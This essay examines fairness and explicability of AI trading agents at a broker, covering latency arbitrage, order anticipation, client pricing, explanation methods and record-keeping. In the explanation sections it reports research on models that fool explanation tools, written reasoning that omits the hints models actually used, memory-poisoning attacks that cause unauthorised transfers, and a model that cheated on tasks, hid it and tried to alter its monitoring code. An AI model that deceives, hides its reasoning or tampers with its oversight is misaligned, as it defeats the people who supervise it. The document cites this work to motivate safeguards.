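Justice includes correcting past inequities. Small clients got less attention from brokers because a human trader's time is expensive and went to large orders. Software can execute an order for 5,000 shares as carefully as one for 500,000. Thiebes and colleagues mention an American guideline to consider whether an AI system reduces unfair discrimination compared with the process it replaces. A broker can check this by measuring the gap in trading costs between small and large clients before and after introducing the agent. Sharing benefits depends on who gets to use the agent and who keeps the savings. Preventing new inequities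 means examining strategies that profit from slower or more predictable traders, which are the subject of most of the disputes.

### Four ideas of a fair market

Angel and McCabe (2010), in *Fairness in Financial Markets*, counted 130 uses of "fair", "unfair" and "fairness" in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law passed that year. Congress defined only "unfair", and only for consumer products. People who argue about fair markets usually mean one of four things by "fair".

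A market is fair if the same rules apply to everyone. Many exchanges rent out space next to their own computers, a practice called co-location. Light takes about five millionths of a second to travel a mile, so a firm in the exchange's building learns of a trade that much sooner than a firm a mile away. Angel and McCabe find co-location procedurally fair because anyone can rent the space at a published price.

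**Equal information** means that nobody should know more than anyone else. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman included it among seven dimensions of market fairness in 1993, along with equal power to process information. Taken literally, these two standards would forbid research. Angel and McCabe ask whether it is unfair that some firms can afford better analysts, or that Warren Buffett has more skill than most investors.

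Under a standard of **equal opportunity to obtain information**, traders may know different things if others could have found them out with similar effort. In the draft working paper *Is high frequency trading fair?*, Gamper (2016) argues similarly that people have a stronger claim to profits they worked for than to profits that came by chance. He considers co-location unfair on other grounds, but rejects the complaint that it is too expensive to be open to all, since a trader can borrow for an investment that pays for itself. But co-location pays for itself only if a firm trades all day, so a pension fund that places one large order a month could borrow the money and never earn it back.

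**Fair outcomes** depend on who ends up better or worse off. Angel and McCabe cite a rule that nobody should gain simply by imposing an equal loss on someone else. Ordinary bargaining would fail that test, because each cent the pension fund saves is a cent less for the seller. A more workable version comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a pensioner, a market maker or a person with no shares would probably accept fast trading that lowers everyone's costs, but reject it if it only moves money from one person to another.

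Equal rules are a sensible minimum among strangers in a market, but they can't settle the disputes below, because all the practices in question satisfy or nearly satisfy them. To judge these practices, the broker has to look at outcomes and at whether the losing side had a real opportunity to protect itself. A client can expect more than a stranger can, because it pays the broker to act on its behalf.

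### The race to trade on old prices

Suppose the fund's agent has an order to buy 1,000 shares at €49.99 in the order book. Index futures suddenly fall, and the share is now worth €49.95. The agent tries to cancel, but a faster firm's sell order arrives first, so the fund pays €40 too much. This is called latency arbitrage. Market makers lose money in the same way and widen their spreads to recover it, so the fund bears some of the cost even on days when no faster firm trades against its outdated orders.

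Everyone can see the futures price, so the winner has no secret information. It profits because the exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm must come first even when several react at the same moment.

For years nobody could measure how much this cost, because ordinary order-book data show trades and successful cancellations but not failed attempts by firms that arrive too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include the failed attempts. The records covered FTSE 350 shares for nine weeks in autumn 2015, or 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The researchers could identify races, in which several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost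 the same time and some succeeded while others failed. They estimated the prize by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

The average share in the FTSE 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, roughly what a firm gains by moving its computer a mile or two closer to the exchange. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order, so it is hard to say why the winner deserved the money.

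An average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money for the winner. But 537 races a day at £2 each come to nearly £1,100 in a single share, and races made up 22% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues express the total as a tax on trading. Dividing race profits by all trading gives a tax of 0.42 basis points, and dividing them by only the trading outside races gives 0.53. At half a basis point, the tax on the fund's €25 million order is €1,250, or a quarter of a cent a share. The fund could never detect this in its own results because noise is about 60 basis points per order. The researchers estimate that the sums at stake in shares worldwide are around $5 billion a year.

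The figure is an average for one exchange in 2015. An agent that leaves many limit orders in the book may pay more than its share, and one that cancels very quickly may pay less. The tax may also have changed since then. AFM reports that firms now compete less on speed and more on model quality and computing power.

Defenders point out that arbitrage keeps related prices in line. Angel and McCabe give the example of a fund that holds the shares in an index. If the fund trades at $100 while the shares it holds are worth $99.90, small investors overpay for the fund until an arbitrageur closes the gap by selling the fund and buying the shares. They add that a few millionths of a second matter only to firms competing for the same fast trades.

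The first point defends arbitrage well but does little to justify the race. A market maker that cancels its outdated offer corrects the price just as well as a firm that trades against that offer, and Hirshleifer's argument implies that correcting it five millionths of a second sooner creates nothing of value. The London data count against the second point. The six most active firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares that changed hands in races but had offered only 42% of them, so on balance they were trading against everyone else. That group includes other professional firms, so the data don't show how much pension funds lost, but the losses clearly extended beyond the six most active firms.

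### Batch auctions and speed bumps

An exchange can remove the race by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then executing them all at a single price. In such a batch auction, arriving five millionths of a second earlier is almost never an advantage, so firms have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that designs which eliminate latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%, which is the 0.53-point tax divided by the average cost of crossing the spread, just over 3 points. For the fund, this is the same €1,250, not an additional saving. The 17% is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that market makers pass on what they no longer lose. Some European venues already hold short auctions throughout the day, and the fund's broker can send part of the order there.

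Exchanges have tried speed bumps more widely, with mixed results. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, giving it time to update certain orders tied to the market price before a fast firm can trade against them. Edwin Hu, in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), found that market quality did not suffer after IEX became a full exchange in 2016, and seems to have improved a little. In 2015, TSX Alpha in Toronto instead introduced a delay for traders who wanted to take an offer but let market makers avoid it. According to Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), firms quoting on Alpha profited while costs rose for other traders in the wider market.

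Alpha's design also breaks with equal rules, since it treats two kinds of order differently to protect one of them. In 2020, the SEC rejected a similar delay proposed by the US exchange Cboe EDGA because the exchange had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination. Batch auctions are easier to defend because they apply one rule to everybody and still change the outcome. However, exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to adopt batch auctions.

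### Trading ahead of a large order

The fund's agent buys steadily, at about 980 shares a minute, and another firm's algorithm can learn to recognise the pattern. Suppose that firm buys 50,000 shares at €50.01 before noon, which helps push the price up. It sells them to the fund's agent in the afternoon at €50.05, for a profit of €2,000. If the fund pays three basis points more over the whole order as a result, it loses €7,500, much more than the firm gains. The other €5,500 goes to ordinary sellers, who get a better price than they otherwise would.

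In order anticipation, an algorithm predicts other investors' orders using only patterns in the market. AFM distinguishes this from front-running, in which a broker uses inside knowledge of a client's order. Human traders have always tried to anticipate orders, but AFM is concerned that self-learning algorithms can do it more consistently and precisely, and can learn to get around the methods large investors use to hide their orders.

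Angel and McCabe defend the practice as guesswork based on public information, and argue that it moves the price to its new level sooner. Their argument is persuasive when the large buyer knows something about the company. But if the fund is buying only because its members' contributions have arrived, there is no new level to reach, and the price will probably fall back when the fund finishes buying.

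The economist Joseph Stiglitz has accused fast traders of stealing the rewards of other people's research. Gamper answers that this depends on why large orders move prices. If a big purchase raises the price simply because it uses up the shares on offer, the rise has nothing to do with research, and an investor who studied the company has no special claim to profit from it. This answer is weaker against the pension fund than against an investor who wanted to keep a profit, because the fund claims no profit from the rise and only wants to avoid paying for it.

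The law professors Merritt Fox and Gabriel Rauterberg and the economist Lawrence Glosten offer another defence, arguing that anticipation hurts only informed traders and so helps pension and index funds. Gamper objects that an algorithm can recognise informed traders only by the size of their orders, and index funds also place large orders. The evidence supports the defence more than he expected. Van Kervel and Menkveld, in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019), found that fast traders at first took the other side of large orders, which helps the investor. They later switched to trading in the same direction, but mainly for the most informed orders. So fast traders might not trade this way around a fund's routine purchase. The study predates today's learning algorithms, and nobody has shown that they are equally selective.

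Batch auctions and speed bumps help little here, because the pattern develops over hours. Large investors protect themselves by splitting orders more finely, spreading them over more venues or moving to dark pools, where nobody can see the waiting orders. AFM warns that this takes trading away from public markets and could leave them with fewer shares on offer and less reliable prices. Small investors would then be worse off, even though they had no part in causing this.

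The broker can test whether its agent is detectable from public market data. Engineers train a program to recognize when the agent is active, then test it on separate data from 200 fifteen-minute periods on different days, with the agent active in half of them. Guessing would get about 100 right. If the program gets 130, the agent is detectable, since luck would produce that result less than once in 10,000 tries. The engineers can then vary the agent's timing and order sizes until the program's score falls, and check how much these changes add to trading costs.

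The broker's own trading desk needs a stricter rule, which is that it must not train its models on clients' orders, even old ones. A model trained on past orders from the fund's agent could detect the agent's next purchase from public data alone, and the broker would then be profiting from information its client had entrusted to it.

### Prices that depend on who is asking

To trade many bonds and currencies, a client asks a dealer for a price, and the dealer's software quotes one according to the client's tier. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system searches the firm's emails, notes of phone calls, service records and past trades whenever a request comes in. The system detects that a client has traded much less over the past two months and has missed agreed targets, so it recommends a lower tier and a wider spread before the quote goes out. FMSB warns that similar clients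 in different regions might get different prices, and that bias in such a model is hard to spot.

Charging by volume is old, lawful and often fair. Large customers cost less to serve per trade, and a client that agreed to a target knows the consequence of missing it. Angel and McCabe cite the philosopher Eugene Heath's account of fairness as similar treatment under a rule, an agreement or a recognised expectation, and a published tier meets that standard.

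Price differences become a problem when the system bases them on reasons that nobody agreed to. An email might reveal that the client has to sell by Friday, or that the client's other dealer has just closed its account. In a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. Charging a client more because it is desperate is the same behaviour, and a model trained to maximise the dealer's revenue would learn to do it without being instructed to.

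The system can also create the evidence for its own recommendations. If a client trades €10 million of bonds a month, paying two extra basis points in spread costs it €2,000 a month. The client sends some of its business elsewhere, and the lower volume leads the model to recommend another downgrade.

Two tests would reveal most of this:

- *Matched clients.* The firm pairs clients that are alike in volume, creditworthiness and the bonds they trade, but differ in something that should not matter, such as region. Suppose that over 200 pairs one region pays 0.6 basis points more on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error is 3 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.21, so the gap is nearly three standard errors from zero and needs a reason.
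- *One change at a time.* Engineers replay old requests through the model and alter a single detail, such as the client's country or the sentence about Friday. If the quote changes, that detail affected the price.

Replaying requests gives cleaner evidence than comparing real clients, because no two clients are alike in every way. Deleting the client's country from the records isn't enough for the model to pass, since it may infer the country from the language of the emails. Before either test, the firm has to write down which differences between clients are allowed to affect a price. Volume and credit risk are easy to justify. I think most dealers would say the same of a record of trades that regularly precede price moves, since these trades cost the dealer money.

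### Dividing scarce shares between clients

Fairness between clients also matters when the broker buys the same share for several of them. Suppose the fund wants 500,000 shares and a small charity wants 5,000, and the broker's software finds 101,000 at €50.00 before the price rises to €50.10. If the software divides these in proportion to order size, each client gets 20% of its order, which is 100,000 shares for the fund and 1,000 for the charity. If it serves the fund first because the fund pays more commission, the charity gets no shares at €50.00 and pays €100 more for those 1,000 shares.

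European rules require the broker to have an allocation policy and to put clients ahead of its own account, but they leave much of the detail to the firm. To check that the software treats clients fairly, the broker records how far each client's average price was from the group's average for each shared purchase. Over a few hundred purchases, these differences should roughly cancel out for every client. If the charity always pays more than the average, the software is favouring other clients.

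Testing raises a similar problem. A broker that releases a new agent in stages starts with small orders, which come mostly from small clients. Those clients would bear the risk of every new version while large clients wait for a proven one. The broker can avoid this by also running the pilot on small pieces of large clients' orders, and by refunding any client whose pilot order costs more than it would have with the old algorithm.

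### Payment for order flow

Some brokers send their customers' orders to a market maker that pays the broker for them. The customer often pays no commission, but may get a slightly worse price than the best one available. Suppose the free broker's price is two cents a share worse than the best price, which a rival broker finds for a €5 commission. The free broker is then cheaper only for orders under 250 shares. On 1,000 shares, the customer loses €20 to save €5. A customer who sees only "no commission" can't work this out.

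In a similar real case, the broker Robinhood paid $65 million in December 2020 to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that inferior prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million, even after subtracting the commissions they had saved, and that the losses were worst on larger orders.

Payment for order flow may not be the main problem. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 identical orders simultaneously through several American brokers. The average cost of buying and selling again ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, and differences in payment for order flow did not explain the range. Market makers were giving different prices for the same trade depending on which broker sent it. Disclosing the payments would not have revealed this to customers, but a broker can check for it by running the same test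 on its own routing software.

The EU no longer relies on disclosure to regulate payment for order flow. It banned the practice in March 2024, and Germany, the only country to use a temporary exemption, had to end it by mid-2026, as Mittelstand Cafe's *Rückvergütungen für Orders seit 1. Juli 2026 auch in Deutschland untersagt* (2026) reports. The ban protects retail clients and clients who have asked to be treated as professionals. A large pension fund is not covered and has to rely on best-execution rules and its contract. Britain's regulator has treated such payments as incompatible with its conflict-of-interest rules since 2012, while American brokers may still accept them if they disclose them.

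Supporters of the practice say it made investing affordable for people with little money, and *Kostenfalle nach EU-Verbot?*, an article in the German regional outlet inFranken, warned savers that investing in funds could become more expensive. The ban forced brokers to change how they work. Trade Republic (2026) announced that it would look for the best price across all relevant exchanges and offer direct access to 30 trading venues. If brokers now charge open fees in place of the hidden cost of worse prices, small savers may pay more and large ones less. Open fees would be easier to compare, but they could still keep some people from investing.

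### Who gets the good software

Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, describe how automated advisers have lowered costs and reached people whom human advisers ignored. They cite Canadian evidence that portfolios managed with a human adviser cost about 2.5% a year, around 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds. On savings of €20,000, that difference is €300 a year. But they warn that an automated adviser can favour its owner's funds, or earn money from routing orders, in ways the client can't see.

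People who can't get regulated advice may ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. AFM points out that such tools fall outside the European rules on investment advice, and that a personalised one could lead a vulnerable investor to take too much risk. People who rely on these chatbots would get confident answers without the legal right to suitable advice that clients of regulated advisers have.

AFM expects the tools themselves to become common among professionals, so that firms gain their advantage from private data and their own model designs. FMSB lists the concentration of data and AI infrastructure in a few firms among the possible risks to fair access and pricing. Co-location, which lets firms rent space for their computers next to an exchange, is defended as fair because it is open to all who pay. That defence does not extend to data the owner won't sell, such as a firm's records of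 its clients' orders.

A broker can't fix this for the whole market, but it decides which of its own clients may use the agent. If the agent saves four basis points, a small fund that buys €1 million of shares a year would save €400. Running the software for one more client costs very little, so the broker should have a reason other than habit for setting a minimum order size. The benefit of wider access is limited because savings from outguessing other traders shrink as more of them use the same agent, but everybody can save by crossing the spread less often.

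### Judging a lawful but doubtful strategy

Dodd-Frank's definition of "unfair" is a good starting point for a firm, even though it covers only consumer products. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Before releasing a strategy, a firm can ask three questions based on it:

1. *Who loses, and how much?* The answer should name a group and give an estimate in euros, per order and per year. "The market" isn't an answer, because somebody in particular pays.
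2. *Could they know about it and avoid it?* Knowing is not enough if avoiding the loss costs more than the loss.
3. *Would the firm describe the strategy to them?* It can keep its formulas secret, but should be willing to say what kind of trading it does and who pays for it.

If a strategy affects strangers in the market and the answers to the last two questions are both negative, the firm should drop it. If only one answer is negative, the firm should go ahead only if it has measured a benefit to others that outweighs the loss. If the strategy affects clients, one negative answer is enough reason to drop it, because clients pay the firm to look after their interests. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the strategy should make the decision and record the reasons.

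| Practice | Who loses | Can they know and avoid it? | Would the firm describe it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency arbitrage | Market makers and anyone with waiting orders, about half a basis point overall | They know, but can avoid it only partly | Yes, in general terms | Only with a measured benefit to others |
| Anticipating large orders from public data | The large investor, €7,500 in the example | Partly, by disguising orders at some cost | Doubtful | Only with a measured benefit, otherwise stop |
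| Charging a client more because it is desperate | That client | No | No | Stop |
| Serving high-paying clients first | Small clients | No | No | Stop |
| Payment for order flow, where lawful | Mostly clients with larger orders | Only if they see the price they gave up | Yes, where the law requires it | Only if each client sees that price |

The answers for order anticipation are the most debatable. A firm that also supplies liquidity to large orders for most of the day might be able to show that investors gain from its presence overall, but it should have to provide figures to support that claim.

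### Does abstaining only help rivals?

A trading firm may reply that if it gives up a profitable strategy, a competitor will take the money and the victims will be no better off. How far this is true depends on the practice.

The argument that one firm's abstaining makes no difference is nearly right for latency arbitrage. Suppose six equally fast firms race to reach an outdated offer. Five want to trade against it, and the sixth is the market maker that posted it and wants to cancel it. The market maker cancels in time in one race out of six. If one rival abstains, it cancels in time in one race out of five, so the chance that a rival takes its offer falls only from 83% to 80%. A slower trader, such as the fund's agent, would have its outdated offer taken either way.

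Order anticipation is different because the harm can grow with each firm that joins in. If three firms each push the fund's price up by one basis point, one that abstains saves the fund €2,500, unless the other two trade more to make up for it. The argument that rivals would cause the harm anyway fails altogether when a firm is dealing with its own clients. No rival can widen the spread that this dealer quotes to its client, or push the charity to the back of this broker's queue, so the harm ends if the firm stops.

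Even where the argument is right about the consequences, it is a better reason for a rule that binds every firm than for continuing to race. A firm that races only because its rivals do would lose little if an exchange made speed worthless by adopting batch auctions, and it would save the cost of its microwave links. It should therefore welcome batch auctions, and if it lobbies against them, it has other reasons for racing.

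## Explaining decisions and naming who answers for them

Explicability requires both intelligibility and accountability. A firm's staff must understand what its trading agent does before they can describe the strategy honestly to clients, and someone must answer for that description if it proves wrong. A broker can meet one requirement without the other, either by fully understanding an agent but making nobody responsible for it, or by putting a director in charge when no one knows how the agent works.

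### What each person needs to know

Suppose the pension fund's agent buys nothing between 1:30 and 2:10 p.m., then buys 5,000 shares at €50.31 each. Four people want to know why, and they need different answers.

| Who asks | Their question | A useful answer | Needed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund | Did the delay cost us money, and was the agent or the market to blame? | The order's cost, split into market movement, spread and the agent's own effect on the price | A day |
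| The supervisor | Is this normal, and what will the agent do next? | How it behaved on similar simulated days | Seconds |
| The engineer | Which input led to this, and would it happen again? | A rerun of the decision with inputs changed | Hours |
| The regulator | What happened in what order, and who knew? | Complete records with names | Possibly years |

Floridi and Cowls want AI to be intelligible to non-experts, such as business customers, as well as to engineers. These groups need different explanations, because the fund's trustees can't use a list of network inputs and the engineer learns little from a cost breakdown. The EU's RTS 6 also requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work.

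### Readable models and added explanations

The broker can use a model simple enough to read, or keep a complex one and add explanations afterwards. A readable model might be a short decision tree, with a branch such as "if the spread is two cents or less and the agent is more than 5,000 shares behind schedule, buy 1,500 shares." A trader can work out in advance what such a model will do. A neural network computes its decision through thousands or millions of multiplications, none of which means anything to a trader.

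Cynthia Rudin argued for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because one that was always right could replace the model. If a simple summary of the agent's behaviour correctly accounts for 95% of its orders, it is wrong about 25 orders in a purchase of 500, and the reader can't tell which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table.

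The broker can test whether that is true of its own agent. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate a neural-network agent, and one tree played a simplified version of the video game Pong perfectly. The broker could train a tree the same way and run it and the network over the same simulated days. If the network saves only 0.2 basis points more than the tree, using the tree, which staff can read, would cost the fund €500 on its €25 million order. If the gap is 3 basis points, or €7,500, the broker has a serious reason to keep the network.

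Readable rules have limits too. A decision tree with 2,000 branches is hardly easier to follow than a neural network. Even when people can read a rule, they may not foresee what it will do in a market, as happened in the 2010 flash crash, when the selling algorithm followed a rule that fits in one sentence.

### A Shapley calculation

Engineers often explain a network's individual decisions with Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For the fund's agent, each input is assigned a share of the difference between the order the agent placed and the order it would place on average without those inputs.

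Suppose the spread is narrow today and the market is volatile:

| What the agent knows | Shares it orders |
|---|---|
| Neither the spread nor the volatility | 1,000 |
| Only the spread | 1,400 |
| Only the volatility | 800 |
| Both | 1,500 |

The agent ordered 500 shares more than the baseline. If it learns the spread first, the spread adds 400 shares and the volatility then adds 100. If it learns the volatility first, the volatility removes 200 shares and the spread then adds 700. Shapley's method takes the average over both sequences:

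spread = (400 + 700) ÷ 2 = 550

volatility = (100 − 200) ÷ 2 = −50

The contributions add up to exactly 500, so they account for the whole order. With more inputs, the method averages over every sequence in which the inputs could be added. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 sequences, so software for larger models usually estimates the contributions from a sample of them.

### How the figures can mislead

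Volatility made the agent buy 100 more shares when it already had data showing that the spread was narrow, although the average effect of −50 suggests that volatility made it slightly more cautious. A supervisor who saw only the average might expect smaller orders during the next volatile hour and get larger ones.

The figures also depend on how the software represents "not knowing" an input. A network needs a number for every input, so the software fills in a missing spread with values from other times. In the example, it drew them from all days. If it drew them only from days as volatile as today, when spreads are usually wider, the agent might order 600 shares on volatility alone instead of 800. Volatility would then contribute −150 and the spread 650, although the agent and the order are the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that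 several versions of the method exist and can give quite different results. Both calculations are defensible. The original describes how the agent uses the volatility figure, while the alternative also counts what volatility implies about the spread. Readers learn very little from the numbers unless the report names the version used.

Filling in values from other days can also create situations that never occur. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in two popular explanation methods. They built models that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless rule for the artificial cases that explanation software generates. The explanations then often pointed to harmless inputs. An execution agent is unlikely to learn to do this unless its training rewards explanations that look good, so the broker should keep explanations out of the reward.

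Shapley values also explain one order at a time. They might attribute a spoofing agent's decoy order entirely to a thin order book, without showing that the agent would cancel it after buying cheaply. Engineers have to rerun the day without the cancelled orders to find that out.

An explanation is therefore a hypothesis to check. An engineer who sees 550 for the spread can widen the recorded spread, run the model again and see whether the order shrinks. For supervisors, the best check is whether explanations help them predict the agent. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by asking people to predict a model's output with and without explanations. Most of the methods they tried didn't clearly improve predictions, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't indicate how much it had helped them. The broker could show its supervisors 200 stored order books and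 ask what the agent did next. If they are right 110 times without explanations and 114 times with them, the difference could easily be luck.

### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain a decision in fluent English, but the explanation is just another output and may not describe how the model reached the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

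*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their aims on tasks too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A decision to buy or wait may not be that hard, so a trading model could make it without relying on its written reasoning.

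Evidence from 2026 is closer to trading. Barton and colleagues' agents made trades just as large after writing out the risk of forced closure, so that calculation apparently didn't determine trade size. In *AlphaForgeBench*, models traded differently on repeated runs of the same task. If a model cited the same facts in every run, those facts can't explain the difference.

AFM holds that firms should not treat a language model's output as evidence of what happened unless they can trace it to source data and a person has reviewed it. AFM is also concerned that models writing regulatory filings may fill gaps in the data with plausible but invented information.

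The broker can test a model's stated reason for a trade by replaying the decision without the information behind that reason. Suppose the stated reason for buying a share is good earnings. If the model buys in 96 of 100 replays with the earnings news and in 93 of 100 without it, the news had little to do with the decision.

### How traders make sense of a neural network

The sociologists Christian Borch and Bo Hee Min have studied how people in trading firms work with systems they can't fully explain. *Machine Learning and Social Action in Markets* (2023) draws on 213 interviews with market participants, 94 of them at firms that use machine learning, and on observations inside one such firm. Borch and Min distinguish first-generation automated trading, in which people wrote the rules, from second-generation trading, in which the systems develop rules themselves. Staff at a second-generation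 firm can't explain an order by finding the line of code someone wrote for it.

*Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (2022) follows one firm's attempts to explain its deep neural network's predictions. The staff partly treated the network as if it were human and partly tried to think about the market the way the network did. Borch and Min liken this relationship to companionship between people and animals.

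The comparison is apt, since a dog's owner can often predict the dog without knowing anything about its brain. A supervisor who has watched an agent for a year may likewise notice when it behaves oddly. But the firm loses this knowledge when the supervisor leaves, and retraining the agent can quickly make it out of date. People who think of a network as a colleague may also see motives that it doesn't have. The study describes how one firm's staff arrived at explanations but doesn't show whether the explanations were correct. The prediction test with stored order books would help to check that.

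### Monitor the outputs or understand the model?

FMSB expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained. Its practitioners prefer to monitor a model's outputs and put independent controls around it. In their example, a price forecast feeds an execution algorithm. It may be impossible to tell which inputs produced the forecast, but the firm can later compare it with the actual price. FMSB says that, at a minimum, a model should give the same output again under equivalent conditions. *AlphaForgeBench* suggests that some language-model traders would not meet this requirement.

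Floridi and Cowls hold that the other four principles depend on explicability. People have to understand the good or harm an AI system is doing before they can call it beneficial or harmless. They need to know how it would act in their place before they delegate to it. They need to know why a serious failure happened to hold the right person accountable for it.

Medical practice gives FMSB some support. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They did have good evidence that it worked.

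Floridi and Cowls are right that an approver needs to understand the agent, but most of that understanding concerns how it behaves rather than how it calculates. The broker learns what good or harm the agent does mainly by measuring costs and effects on the market. It can learn how the agent would act by running the agent through several hundred simulated days. FMSB is right that neither task requires examining the network's internal calculations.

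However, monitoring works only if errors show up in the outputs early enough for the firm to act on them. A firm can score a forecast thousands of times a day, but detecting a two-point rise in the agent's costs would take about 14,000 orders on each side. Monitoring also can't detect a fault that appears only in a crash until a crash happens.

The same output can also have different causes. A dealer's software may widen a quote because the client is a poor credit risk, or because an email revealed that the client has to sell by Friday. FMSB concedes that a firm using such software might struggle to explain its prices or show that they were fair, and that less transparent techniques could delay the detection of risks to the whole market.

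Monitoring is enough for a forecast because its errors are frequent and easy to measure. When a decision singles out a client, the firm should be able to show what caused it, and a readable model is the surest way to do that. The fund's execution agent falls between these cases. It can reasonably be a neural network if the broker tests it well and can reconstruct any decision that the fund or a regulator questions.

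### Records for replaying a trade

To replay a decision, an investigator gives the same model the same information and checks that it produces the same order. AFM reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards, however complex the model. For the fund's agent, the broker needs to keep:

- every price and other input as the agent received it, with the time of arrival, including errors that somebody later corrected;
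- the exact version of the model, with its weights, code, settings and any random numbers it used;
- the objective, meaning the reward formula, with the date and author of each change;
- the limits in force at that moment, in the mandate and at the gateway;
- every order, change and cancellation, with the exchange's replies;
- every alert, approval, override and stop, with names and times.

An agent may randomise its timing to hide a large order from rivals, and a replay without the same random numbers would produce a different schedule. If the agent stores notes for later use, as some language-model agents do, the replay also needs a copy of that memory. AFM describes research in which attackers planted false instructions in the memories of cryptocurrency agents, which could then make unauthorised transfers much later, so the cause would not appear in a log of the agent's last few inputs.

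The broker should also record decisions to do nothing, since waiting can be expensive. If the agent makes a decision every second using 200 inputs of eight bytes each, the inputs for a trading day of eight and a half hours take up about 49 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

The engineer can use these records to explain the purchase at €50.31. The stored model produces the same order when it is run on the recorded inputs. The engineer then notices that the price of index futures had been frozen since 1:30. When the engineer replaces the frozen price with the true prices, the agent buys steadily from 1:30 onwards, so the frozen feed caused the delay. Someone now has to answer for why the agent kept trading on that feed.

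If the replay had produced a different order, the records would be missing something. The broker can look for such gaps in advance by replaying 1,000 randomly chosen decisions each month. If all of them match, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its decisions are impossible to reproduce.

The agent must not be able to alter its own records, so a separate system should write the log. AFM cites an experiment at Anthropic in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks, hid the cheating and tried to modify the code that monitored it.

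For each material change to trading software, RTS 6 requires firms to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency firms must also keep detailed order records for five years. The broker should also log each retrained set of weights as a material change and name the person who approved it.

### Owners for code, use and oversight

FMSB recommends that every AI agent have a code owner and a business owner who oversees its use and risks. The broker should add a third owner from outside the trading desk to provide oversight, because the other two gain when the agent stays in service.

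| Owner | Who at the broker | Answers for | Has the power to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Head of execution research | Whether the agent works as documented and passed its tests | Withdraw a version |
| Business use | Head of the execution desk | Whether the agent suits the fund's order, and what it costs the fund | Take it off an order |
| Oversight | Head of trading risk | Independent limits, alerts and records | Stop it and refuse a restart |

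The fund's investment officer remains responsible for the decision to buy the shares and for the price limit. Each entry at the broker should name a person and a deputy, since naming only "the quant team" leaves no individual to explain a decision. FMSB adds that owners need monitoring figures, alerts and the means to intervene. Without these, owners would be held responsible for problems they couldn't detect or stop.

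In the United States, FINRA already identifies some of these people. Since 2017, it has required people at its member firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register and pass the securities traders' exam.

Suppose a retrained version overpays by two cents a share, costing the fund €10,000. The code owner answers for it if the tests were skipped. The business owner answers if the cost reports showed the problem and nobody acted, and the oversight owner answers if the reports never reached anyone. All three may have failed. The fund doesn't have to find out who failed, because its claim is against the broker.

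### Why the firm stays answerable

The AFM states that market participants remain fully accountable for what their systems do, even when those systems use self-learning models. A broker therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model made the decision, although proving intent under market-abuse law is a separate difficulty.

Britain adds personal responsibility through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

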